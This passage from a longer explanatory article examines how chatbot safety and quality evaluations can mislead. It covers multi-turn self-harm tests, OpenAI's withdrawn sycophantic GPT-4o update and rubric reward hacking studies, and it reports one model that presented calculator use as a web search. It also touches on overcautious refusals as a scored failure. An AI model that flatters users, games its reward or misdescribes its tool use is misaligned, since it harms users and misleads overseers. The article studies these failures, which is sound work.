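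The columns also use different criteria. In the multi-turn conversations, Anthropic checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions, offers resources without being overbearing, and avoids both refusing too much and sharing too much. Some of the failures in Opus 4.1's 44% may therefore have been clumsy or overcautious rather than dangerous. A single-message test with equally demanding criteria might also have separated the models, so the table doesn't prove that the conversational format caused the difference. It does show that similar scores on an easy single-message test are poor evidence that models will behave similarly in conversations.

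Anthropic reports separately on harmless requests, such as questions about suicide prevention research. Opus 4.1 refused none of these, and the other two models refused 0.075%, so the models did not get their high scores by refusing everything.

### Why the score falls in a conversation

Scores can fall sharply in longer conversations even if a model's safeguards don't weaken, because small failure rates per turn add up. Suppose that one bad reply is enough to fail the conversation and that replies fail independently. Over 20 risky messages, an arbitrary number, Opus 4.1's single-message pass rate of 97.2% gives a conversation pass rate of 0.972²⁰, or about 57%. The rates for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 give 77% and 75%. These results happen to be close to two of the three multi-turn scores in the table, but the real tests may have had fewer turns and graded them differently.

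To detect degradation, a tester has to compare the model's responses to the same kind of risky message early and late in a conversation, much as Li, Liu and colleagues did for persona drift. A lower success rate at later turns would support OpenAI's statement that the safeguards weaken, whereas a constant rate would mean that long conversations mainly give the model more chances to fail.

The fix depends on why the model fails in long conversations. If every reply has the same small chance of failing, better training on single messages will help in long conversations too. If safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer, developers need to train the model on long conversations or add software outside it that intervenes.

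Anthropic's real conversations also raise the possibility that a model's bad replies make its next one worse, because the model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. The replays by Li, Li and colleagues suggest that on ordinary tasks, a model's earlier replies do only a little harm on average.

The scores don't show how strong this effect is. Opus 4.1 did much worse on the real conversations than in the multi-turn test, but Opus 4.5 did slightly better on them, even though Anthropic considers the real conversations the harder test. A cleaner experiment would run each conversation twice, once with the bad replies and once with good ones in their place.

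### Fixed dialogues and simulated users

Tests of conversations come in two main forms. In a fixed dialogue, such as Anthropic's continued conversations, the earlier messages are already written and the judge grades only the model's next response. Every model gets the same input, which makes comparisons fair, and each has only one chance to fail. But the model being tested had no part in creating the situation. It might have steered the user toward help 20 messages earlier, or made matters worse than the script does.

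OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking describes an alternative, "dynamic" tests in which a simulated user responds to what the model writes, so an early mistake can affect the rest of the conversation. The company introduced these tests ahead of GPT-5.3 Instant, and they cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The card also reports a statistically significant improvement in self-harm scores over GPT-5.2 Thinking, but on the Production Benchmarks rather than the dynamic tests.

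Simulated users may not behave like real ones. Someone in distress may be vague, joke about it, change the subject for an hour, or leave and come back. If the simulated user states the danger more plainly than real people do, the test will be too easy. The models also no longer face the same conversation, because a model that asks a good question early may make the rest of its conversation easier. That advantage is fair, but it makes individual failures harder to compare.

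Even two multi-turn tests from one company can give different impressions. In the same post, Anthropic reports on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which the Raines' lawyers also allege of GPT-4o. One Claude model acted out a scenario with the tested model over dozens of exchanges, another graded the transcript, and people spot-checked the grades. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 all scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and encouraging delusions, where lower is better.

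When Anthropic had the same three models continue older real conversations, Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had not selected conversations with inappropriate replies, so some may have needed no correction. This makes the absolute rates hard to interpret, but the differences between models are more informative. Anthropic attributes Haiku's higher rate to training that emphasized pushing back, which users can find excessive. It says it reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5.

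### Missing categories and missing history

Tests on longer conversations still measure only the categories in their rubrics. On OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, scored 89.3% for self-harm intent and 85.8% for self-harm instructions. The same version scored 25.1% for mental health, a category that covers conversations in which the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI added this category to its standard safety tests only with the October addendum.

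The two self-harm scores did not show that weakness, and one of them did not show the repair either. In the version OpenAI released on October 3, the mental health score rose to 94.4% while the score for self-harm intent stayed at 89.3%. This is another case of masking, even though the tests already used conversations.

Tests are also limited by how much history they include. According to the complaint, Adam Raine used ChatGPT from September 2024 to April 2025, a much longer period than a test with a few dozen exchanges covers. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or across several. To test for those, a developer would need simulated users who return over days or weeks, and a judge that sees the earlier conversations. The developer would also have to decide how much a chatbot should remember about someone's worst moments, which is partly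 a question of privacy.

Anthropic ran its self-harm tests without the system prompt normally used on Claude's website, to measure the model's underlying tendencies. The website also has other safeguards, such as a separate classifier that scans conversations and can display a banner with crisis resources, so the product might do better than the results in the table. A company that builds its own assistant on Claude won't necessarily have the same protections and would have to test its own version.

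The companies also wrote the criteria for their own tests, and an outside group with different criteria can reach a less favorable verdict. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that rates technology for families, tested Claude with teenage users in mind, although Anthropic requires users to be adults. Its testers found that Claude offered crisis resources and held firm when they pushed back or tried to change the subject. Common Sense Media still advises teenagers not to use Claude for mental health or emotional support. Its reason is that a general assistant can't reliably judge when to provide information, when to listen and when to send someone to a person who can help.

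## The April 2025 ChatGPT update that passed its evaluations

Users can also score an assistant by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o partly because users in a trial had liked it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company explained the episode briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and in more detail on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

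OpenAI uses "sycophancy" to mean more than flattery. It says the updated model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. A definition quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also includes a cause: the model shapes its answers to look better to the people rating them, "rather than actually improving the responses". That is a plausible cause of the April problem, but flattering replies alone don't prove that it was the cause.

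Suppose a man writes that his sister forgot his birthday and that he is going to tell her never to call again. A sycophantic assistant replies that he deserves better and offers to write the message. The reply is warm, clear and relevant, and it wouldn't violate a content policy.

### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it on Friday. It watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday could see the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

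The new system prompt was a stopgap. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's output less than post-training, the later stage of training in which developers shape the model's behavior.

### What each check could detect

OpenAI ran four kinds of check on the update before releasing it. One was offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of prompts and covered math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI says the results generally looked good, especially on behavior. None of the evaluations it used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy, so the reply to the angry brother could have scored well on personality and usefulness without anyone checking whether it was good for him.

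The omission is odd because OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Researchers at the company were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help, and also high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. The brother is neither malicious nor asking a medical question. OpenAI had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block launches, so even a sycophancy test might not have stopped the update.

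In the third check, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", experienced staff talked to the model. This check was the best suited to finding unanticipated faults, since the testers didn't have to fit their impressions into a fixed set of scores. Some were concerned about a change in tone and style. Others said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off.

The last check was an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and users seemed to like the new model. All of these measure approval or use, so the brother's conversation could count in the model's favor, since he might well click thumbs-up and come back the next day for help with his sister's answer.

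A thumbs-up is a per-turn score that comes from the user instead of an LLM judge. The brother gives it before he sends the message, so it can't reflect whether he later regrets sending it. In its first account, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Who rates the answer also matters. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. An outside rater would have less reason than the brother to enjoy hearing that he is right in his quarrel with his sister.

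### The decision to launch

OpenAI then had to choose between good test results and a few testers' unease. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary that reuses the title of OpenAI's post, thinks the company's biggest miss was putting automated evaluations and A/B tests ahead of the testers' concerns.

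The testers were right this time, but one case doesn't show that OpenAI should always have deferred to them. If they also found earlier updates "slightly off", and those updates turned out fine, their unease was weak evidence. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year, so it could have compared the testers' impressions with how those updates turned out, but it published no such comparison. Lambert points out that odd-feeling models are common and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them.

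OpenAI could also have delayed the update for a few days instead of launching or shelving it, which would have done little harm to a product of that size. In that time, it could have asked the uneasy testers for the conversations that bothered them, written a hundred similar prompts, and compared the old and new versions' replies.

Accounts differ on whether testers flagged the update as sycophantic. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarizes a New York Times investigation, which reported that a version labeled "HH" won the A/B tests because users returned more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, but management approved it to prioritize engagement. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy.

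Both could be true if the team gave its warning outside the formal testing. But the difference affects the fix. If the testers said only that something felt off, OpenAI needed a way to turn that impression into a specific test. If they named sycophancy, OpenAI already had the diagnosis and needed a rule that required acting on it, as Lumivate did for its judge's bug notes.

Lambert rejects the idea that OpenAI wanted a flattering model to keep people using it. He says of the leading people who train model behavior at AI companies that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar." This is some evidence about the trainers' motives, but weaker evidence about the motives of the managers the Times accuses, who chose which version to release.

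### The missing category and the new reward

The good evaluation results are a case of masking, since none of the scores measured sycophancy. That holds whatever made the model sycophantic.

The problem arose in training, which may also have involved a Goodhart effect. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, which are scored with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

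An invented calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose training combines two scores, and *w* is the weight on user approval:

total reward = (1 − *w*) × primary score + *w* × approval score

The assistant could give the brother the flattering reply, or a frank one suggesting that he wait a day and ask his sister what happened.

| Reply | Primary score | Approval score | Total at *w* = 0.2 | Total at *w* = 0.4 |
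|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The primary signal always scores the frank reply higher, but training rewards flattery once approval has more than a third of the weight. Changes that look harmless one at a time could therefore do damage together. If two new signals both rewarded agreement as approval does, and each had a weight of 0.2, neither alone would make training reward flattery, but the two together would.

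Part of OpenAI's explanation is that the primary signal lost influence. This is a change in weighting, and the signal may have stayed just as accurate. The possible Goodhart effect is in the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the ratings were linked to quality. If training then taught the model to win approval for bad advice as well as good, the ratings would have become a worse guide to quality.

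Thumbs ratings would also have become a worse release check, because OpenAI used them both to train the model and to judge it in the A/B test. A model that has learned to get thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them. The side-by-side preferences and usage figures were separate measures, but they could also rise if users liked being agreed with.

OpenAI has published little evidence for this explanation. It calls the explanation an "early assessment" and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI says memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI has not reported a controlled experiment that could separate these causes, such as a comparison of the update with and without the new reward. It also published no figures on how well thumbs-up and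 thumbs-down ratings tracked quality before and after training.

It is unclear how new the use of thumbs data was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be using it this way for the first time, after collecting it for years. But in its first account, OpenAI described user signals such as thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models. The new element may have been a separate reward based on the data or a larger weight on it.

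Lambert goes further than OpenAI, inferring that the company trained a model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and that this model was too easy to exploit. He adds that when there are several rewards, reinforcement learning "will always hillclimb on the simplest one." His inference is reasonable, but it is based on OpenAI's own post. His "always" is too strong, because in the example above, training favors the frank reply when approval has a small enough weight.

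Some of the trouble may have started before the late-April update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI's leaders received an influx of puzzling emails in March from people who were having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT. A reward introduced in the April update can't explain those emails, although they don't prove that the model was sycophantic in March.

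### What OpenAI promised and then measured

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to consider blocking launches over behavior problems, including problems with personality. It committed to block launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers could try some models before launch, and said it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction.

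OpenAI published its first sycophancy scores that August, in the GPT-5 system card. On a fixed set of messages chosen because they could elicit a bad response, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the reasoning version 0.040, where lower is better. OpenAI also ran early A/B tests on real traffic. In a random sample of single responses from those tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with the main GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

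The two results agree, which is reassuring, but they may not be independent of training. OpenAI had scored GPT-5's responses for sycophancy and used that score as a reward. If the same grader, or a similar one, produced the published results, GPT-5 may have learned partly to score well with that grader. The baseline was the latest version of GPT-4o, so the comparison doesn't show whether the new test would have caught the April update. OpenAI could find out by running the test on the version it withdrew.

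By 2026, sycophancy no longer had its own score in the safety results for ChatGPT's default models. Neither the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) from May nor the August update card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), has a section on it. The closest measure is emotional reliance, which OpenAI assesses in dynamic tests with simulated users. The two overlap only partly, since a user can get bad advice without becoming dependent on the chatbot.

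These tests check every reply in the conversation, but the published score is still a per-turn average, the share of replies that comply with policy. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.961 on emotional reliance, compared with 0.989 for the model it replaced. If each conversation had 20 replies and failures were independent, about 45% of Sol's conversations would be free of violations, compared with 80% for the older model. OpenAI made the test deliberately difficult and considers the two models comparable on it, so the gap may be noise. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same kind of metric and reports an improvement over Sol.

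The criterion is also narrow. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI's mental health and reliance metrics measure only whether a reply broke policy, when it matters more whether the reply helped or harmed the user.

The August release partly resembles the April 2025 decision. Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on the simulated self-harm conversations, but OpenAI released it after seeing no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments, and promised to investigate the discrepancy. Unlike in April, the online evidence covered how the model behaved, not only whether users liked it.

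OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a newer method that could help find problems nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI takes recent real conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. Graders then look for 20 known kinds of bad behavior, and an automated audit searches for new ones. The conversations are a broad sample of ordinary use, so they offer many chances to catch a model that has started agreeing with everyone.

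In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on several GPT-5 releases. For types of disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. However, its frequency estimates can still be badly wrong. One deceptive behavior was 21 times as common in GPT-5.4 as predicted. The model used a browser tool as a calculator but presented this as a search.

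The graders label only the new final reply. That could be enough to catch the brother's bad advice, but not to tell whether the model would keep agreeing with him over the following week. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments, but those estimates were for behaviors such as misleading users about tool use, which may be easier to detect in a single reply than a habit of agreement.

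## Training an assistant on a judge's rubric

An LLM judge's score becomes a training target when it serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, just as users' ratings did with ChatGPT's thumbs-up reward. In automatic prompt optimization, software repeatedly rewrites the assistant's instructions, without changing the model, and keeps whichever version scores best, much as the kitchenware shop's team did by hand.

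A small calculation shows how this can lower quality. Suppose a team has ten units of effort (engineers' days, say, or training examples) to split between style, *s*, and state-tracking, *t*. Both have diminishing returns, and the metric counts only style:

true value = √*s* + √*t*, where *s* + *t* = 10

metric = √*s*

| Style | State-tracking | Metric | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
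| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Moving from an even split to all style raises the metric by 41% and lowers true value by 29%. A team that starts with a curt assistant, at *s* = 1, improves both numbers until it reaches the even split, so it has good reason to trust the metric. Most of the loss after that point comes from the final unit of effort, which raises the metric by 5% and lowers true value by 21%.

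The result holds only if style and state-tracking compete for the same effort. If the team could improve style without taking effort from state-tracking, the higher score would do no harm.

### A general model of an incomplete metric

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this result. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, and more of each is better. Limited resources cap how much of these attributes the world can hold at once. The machine's proxy for what people want counts only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

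Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

The second theorem covers how bad the outcome can get. It assumes, loosely, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, as happens when every attribute has diminishing returns. If at least one omitted attribute can also fall far enough, optimizing the proxy eventually takes people's overall utility below any given level, regardless of the optimization method.

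The ten-unit example obeys the first theorem, since state-tracking ends at zero. But it can't go below zero, so the loss stops at 29%.

Real assistants depart from the model in several ways:

- Teams stop long before the score reaches its maximum.
- A more capable model can improve style and state-tracking together, which amounts to having more resources.
- A style judge that confuses criteria may partly reward attributes that its rubric omits.
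- The worst case varies. A lost coffee order costs a few dollars, but a forgotten dairy allergy can put someone in hospital.

The theorems are therefore a reason to check the omitted attributes, and they don't predict how much a particular assistant will deteriorate.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyze two remedies. The first is to hold the omitted attributes constant while the machine improves the others. A software team could approximate this with tests that fail whenever an order goes missing. The second is to keep changing the proxy so that it covers whatever currently adds the most utility per unit of resources. At *s* = 8 and *t* = 2, for example, a little more effort on state-tracking adds twice as much value as the same effort on style, so the team should switch metrics. The second remedy is guaranteed to work only if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly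 enough for people to react.

### Proxy reward and true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. At the time, developers usually trained on the score of a reward model, a model that predicts which of two replies a person would prefer. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers used one large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, optimized a chatbot to score well on those, and tracked the large model's score as the "true" reward.

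They optimized in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-*n*, which means generating *n* replies and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases, the true reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. They fitted these curves:

best-of-*n*: true reward = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: true reward = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here *d* measures how far the chatbot's replies have moved from those of the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. On the best-of-*n* curve, the true reward peaks at *d* = α/2β and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance.

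Best-of-*n* is the closer match to a team that keeps its highest-scoring version, and its optimization pressure grows slowly as candidates are added. By the paper's formula, going from 20 candidates to 60,000 only a little more than doubles the distance *d*. The match is loose, because best-of-*n* picks a new winner for every message, while a team picks one set of instructions for all of them. Still, a few dozen hand-written versions probably carry less risk than a long training run.

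Larger reward models and more preference data reduced the damage. The experiment's main weakness is that the "true" reward also came from a model, so the curves leave out any error that human raters would make. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve in methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model.

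Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), and these four kinds help to classify the examples so far. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes them.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score differs from the goal, so the top scorer is partly lucky | A team tries 20 sets of instructions and ships the one with the highest noisy score |
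| Extremal | The link between score and goal changes at extreme values | True value falls once style takes more than half the effort |
| Causal | Changing the score doesn't change the goal, although the two were correlated | The kitchenware shop removes curt replies, which used to accompany lost refunds, and the refunds stay lost |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims games the metric | A contractor whose fee depends on the brand-voice score tunes the assistant to that one judge |

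Regressional effects make gains smaller than they look. If the variance of the judge's random errors is three times the variance of the versions' real quality, a version that scores eight points above average has an expected quality only two points above average. When errors follow a bell curve, as assumed here, a higher score still means higher expected quality, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall in true reward mainly to extremal effects. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if large errors are common enough, the very highest scores can go with lower quality.

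### Where rubric scores and quality diverge

Many developers now train on rubrics instead of a reward model when a task has no checkable answer. Each training question has its own list of criteria, an LLM judge marks each as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model, but it is still a proxy for quality. Three studies from 2026 tracked a rubric score and a separate quality measure during training.

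Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions. Either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the answers against rubrics to set the reward. At regular checkpoints, a panel of three frontier models scored the answers on the same rubrics, but their scores were not used in training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

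With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score leveled off. Early in training on medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. By the end, that share had risen to 65%. Part of the increase may mean only that real improvements had become rarer, leaving false credits as a larger share. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

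The strong judge's scores stayed close to the panel's and HealthBench scores kept rising, so the problem seemed solved. But when the frontier models compared the trained medical model's answers with the original model's, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric and the original on 78.4% without it. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower for overall quality.

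A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to errors or unwanted material. HealthBench also puts most of its weight, 76%, on things to include, which may be why its scores kept rising. An outside benchmark is a weak check if it shares the training rubric's bias.

In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues, also at the data company Scale AI, trained Qwen3 models and had two judges grade them every 20 steps on questions outside the training set. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, also supplied the training reward, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the independent judge. On medical questions, both judges' scores for the larger 8B model rose until about step 240. The independent judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2% to an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

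A three-point drop is weaker evidence of a decline than it seems. The peak is the best of 30 noisy checkpoints, so later scores would tend to fall below it even if quality had stayed level, which is the regressional effect again. The science result is stronger evidence, since the independent score fell by 21.5 points. However, every answer late in that run reached the length limit, so some of the loss may come from answers that were cut off.

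*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the earliest and steepest decline. Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics and scored on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Rubric coverage, the usual score, rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The appropriateness score uses physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. In a separate set of runs, appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps.

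When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters. The reply met neither of the two physician criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text.

The untrained model is an imperfect standard, because some of its appropriateness came from cautious answers that left out most of what the rubrics required. But two judges without a rubric also preferred it, one in about two-thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all.

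When the scores diverge therefore depends on the independent measure. Training seemed useful for about the first 200 steps when judged by a stronger model or HealthBench's ordinary rubrics, but harmful almost at once when judged by the physicians' criteria for appropriateness. The studies used different models and settings, so their step counts aren't exactly comparable. Still, a team that stops training when one outside score peaks could have already made the assistant worse in ways that score doesn't measure.

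### Repairs to the judge and the rubric

The most obvious fix is to use a stronger judge. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, this reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95. But a stronger judge can't add criteria that the rubric lacks.

Stopping early also helps. Yang and colleagues say their independent judge costs 20 times as much as the training judge, which makes it too expensive to run on every answer but affordable every 20 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues describe a signal that needs no outside judge. They measure how much the model's answers still depend on having the rubric in its prompt. That dependence shrinks as the model learns what the rubric rewards, and when it stops shrinking, quality has usually stopped improving too. In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked.

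Yang and colleagues' method drops a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no criterion earns a reward every time. On science questions with the 8B model, this raised the average late score from 50.4% to about 57%. Scores still declined, but more slowly, and the model trained on all the criteria had peaked at 67.5%. A team with an independent judge would have gained more by keeping the version from that peak. An existing method that gives more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most did slightly worse than unmodified training, although in a single run.

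*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changes how the criteria are combined. In a weighted sum, an answer that misses the crucial decision can make up the lost points by meeting easy, minor criteria. The paper tested this before any training by editing answers and measuring the change in reward. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Any team with a rubric could run the same test.

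The paper's method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a condition that cancels the credit, such as the answer delaying urgent care. In the kettle case, one group could require that the assistant get the order number, issue the refund and tell the customer when the money will arrive. An assistant that did everything except issue the refund would earn no credit for that group, instead of two-thirds of it.

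| Medical training reward (Qwen3-4B) | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

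Every change to how the criteria combine helped, while changing the weights or the length had almost no effect. Asking the judge for one overall score, the simplest option, worked as well as ProRubric in medicine but recovered much less in science.

The paper presents aggregation as the main cause of the problem, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues blame what rubrics leave out. The table supports both explanations. ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost, so well over half of the loss remained. Longer answers still earned more under ProRubric because it adds the group scores together. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubrics before training begins.

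### Gains on independent measures

The experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also provide good evidence for rubric training. The ordinary weighted sum raised Qwen3-4B's average over seven benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.6, and ProRubric raised it to 46.9. Most of those benchmarks rely on LLM judges, but two are exams with fixed answers. The weighted sum raised the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 41.1 to 44.7, but lowered the score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 65.2 to 62.6. ProRubric left the MedQA score almost unchanged.

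Writing improved the most. Scores on one writing benchmark rose from 49.2 to 64.6, and judges without a rubric preferred the trained model almost every time. The paper doesn't settle why writing didn't have the same problem, but it raises the possibility that models work extra material into a piece of writing, whereas they append it to a medical answer.

A rubric can therefore be a good target in one field and a bad one in another, even with the same training method. None of these studies trained a model on brand voice alone. A rubric that narrow would leave out far more than the medical rubrics did, so it should be riskier if style competes with the rest of the job, but that is inferred from the model, not measured.

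### Customer-service agents

The medical and science experiments judged single replies, so they don't show how rubric training affects an assistant's handling of an order or refund that takes several turns. Two companies have trained customer-service agents on related rewards, and both report that task success rose.

Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, describe OlaMind, an agent from ByteDance. They first trained a model to imitate the reasoning of expert staff. They then used reinforcement learning, with rewards for dialogue quality, policy compliance, correct tool use and meeting a rubric written for each case. After a second round of imitation, they repeated the reinforcement learning with added penalties for excessive length, business risks such as overpromising, and hallucinations (statements that don't fit the facts or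 the retrieved evidence). The table tracks one of their models.

| Stage | Dialogue quality (1 to 5) | Policy compliance (1 to 5) | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.28 | 3.33 | 23.7% |
| After imitating experts | 3.81 | 3.43 | 43.9% |
| After rubric-based training | 4.25 | 4.15 | 38.1% |
| After training with penalties | 4.03 | 4.19 | 19.7% |

A team that tracked only dialogue quality would have been very pleased with the third row, even though the model now hallucinated much more often than before training. Their metric masked the increase, but the rubric reward didn't cause it. Hallucinations rose during the imitation stage, and rubric-based training then reduced them a little, as it did in the two other models the researchers trained.

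Hallucinations fell below their original level only after the company penalized them directly, which somewhat reduced dialogue quality. The actual drop in hallucinations may be smaller than measured, because the penalty and the test used the same detection method, which matched human labels 82.6% of the time.

The live results don't depend on that detector. In A/B tests covering 65% of traffic in two services, issue resolution rose by an average of 23.67% and transfers to human staff fell by 6.6%, compared with the model already in use. This is the best evidence here that training on judges' scores can go along with more solved problems. However, the tests compared the whole OlaMind system with its predecessor, so they can't isolate the rubric's contribution. The definition of "resolution" also matters, because if an issue counts as resolved when the customer stops asking, the figure includes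 customers who gave up.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, built a reward that covers both single turns and whole conversations for an agent at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company:

reward for a turn = customer's final satisfaction + score for that turn − penalty for costly actions

An LLM judge scores each turn on principles such as empathy, logic and compliance. At the end of the conversation, a simulated customer gives a satisfaction score based on its mood and whether the agent solved the problem. A penalty applies when the agent gives compensation, and it grows when average spending exceeds the budget. Without this penalty, an agent could learn to please customers by compensating everyone.

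The paper reports that, in simulated food-delivery cases, its method resolved tasks better and at lower cost than other training methods and leading commercial models. Including the outcome in the reward addresses the main gap in per-turn scoring, but the outcome here is judged partly by the customer's opinion, so a false refund confirmation could still earn a high reward.

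## Evaluations rebuilt to find conversation-level failures

A false refund confirmation can look fine in the messages, but the payment record would show that no refund was made. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests customer-service agents by checking what they did to the company's records, and ignores how the conversation reads.

### Comparing the final database with the goal

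τ-bench has 115 tasks set in a shop and 50 at an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent gets a policy document and tools that read or change a database. When the conversation ends, a program calculates:

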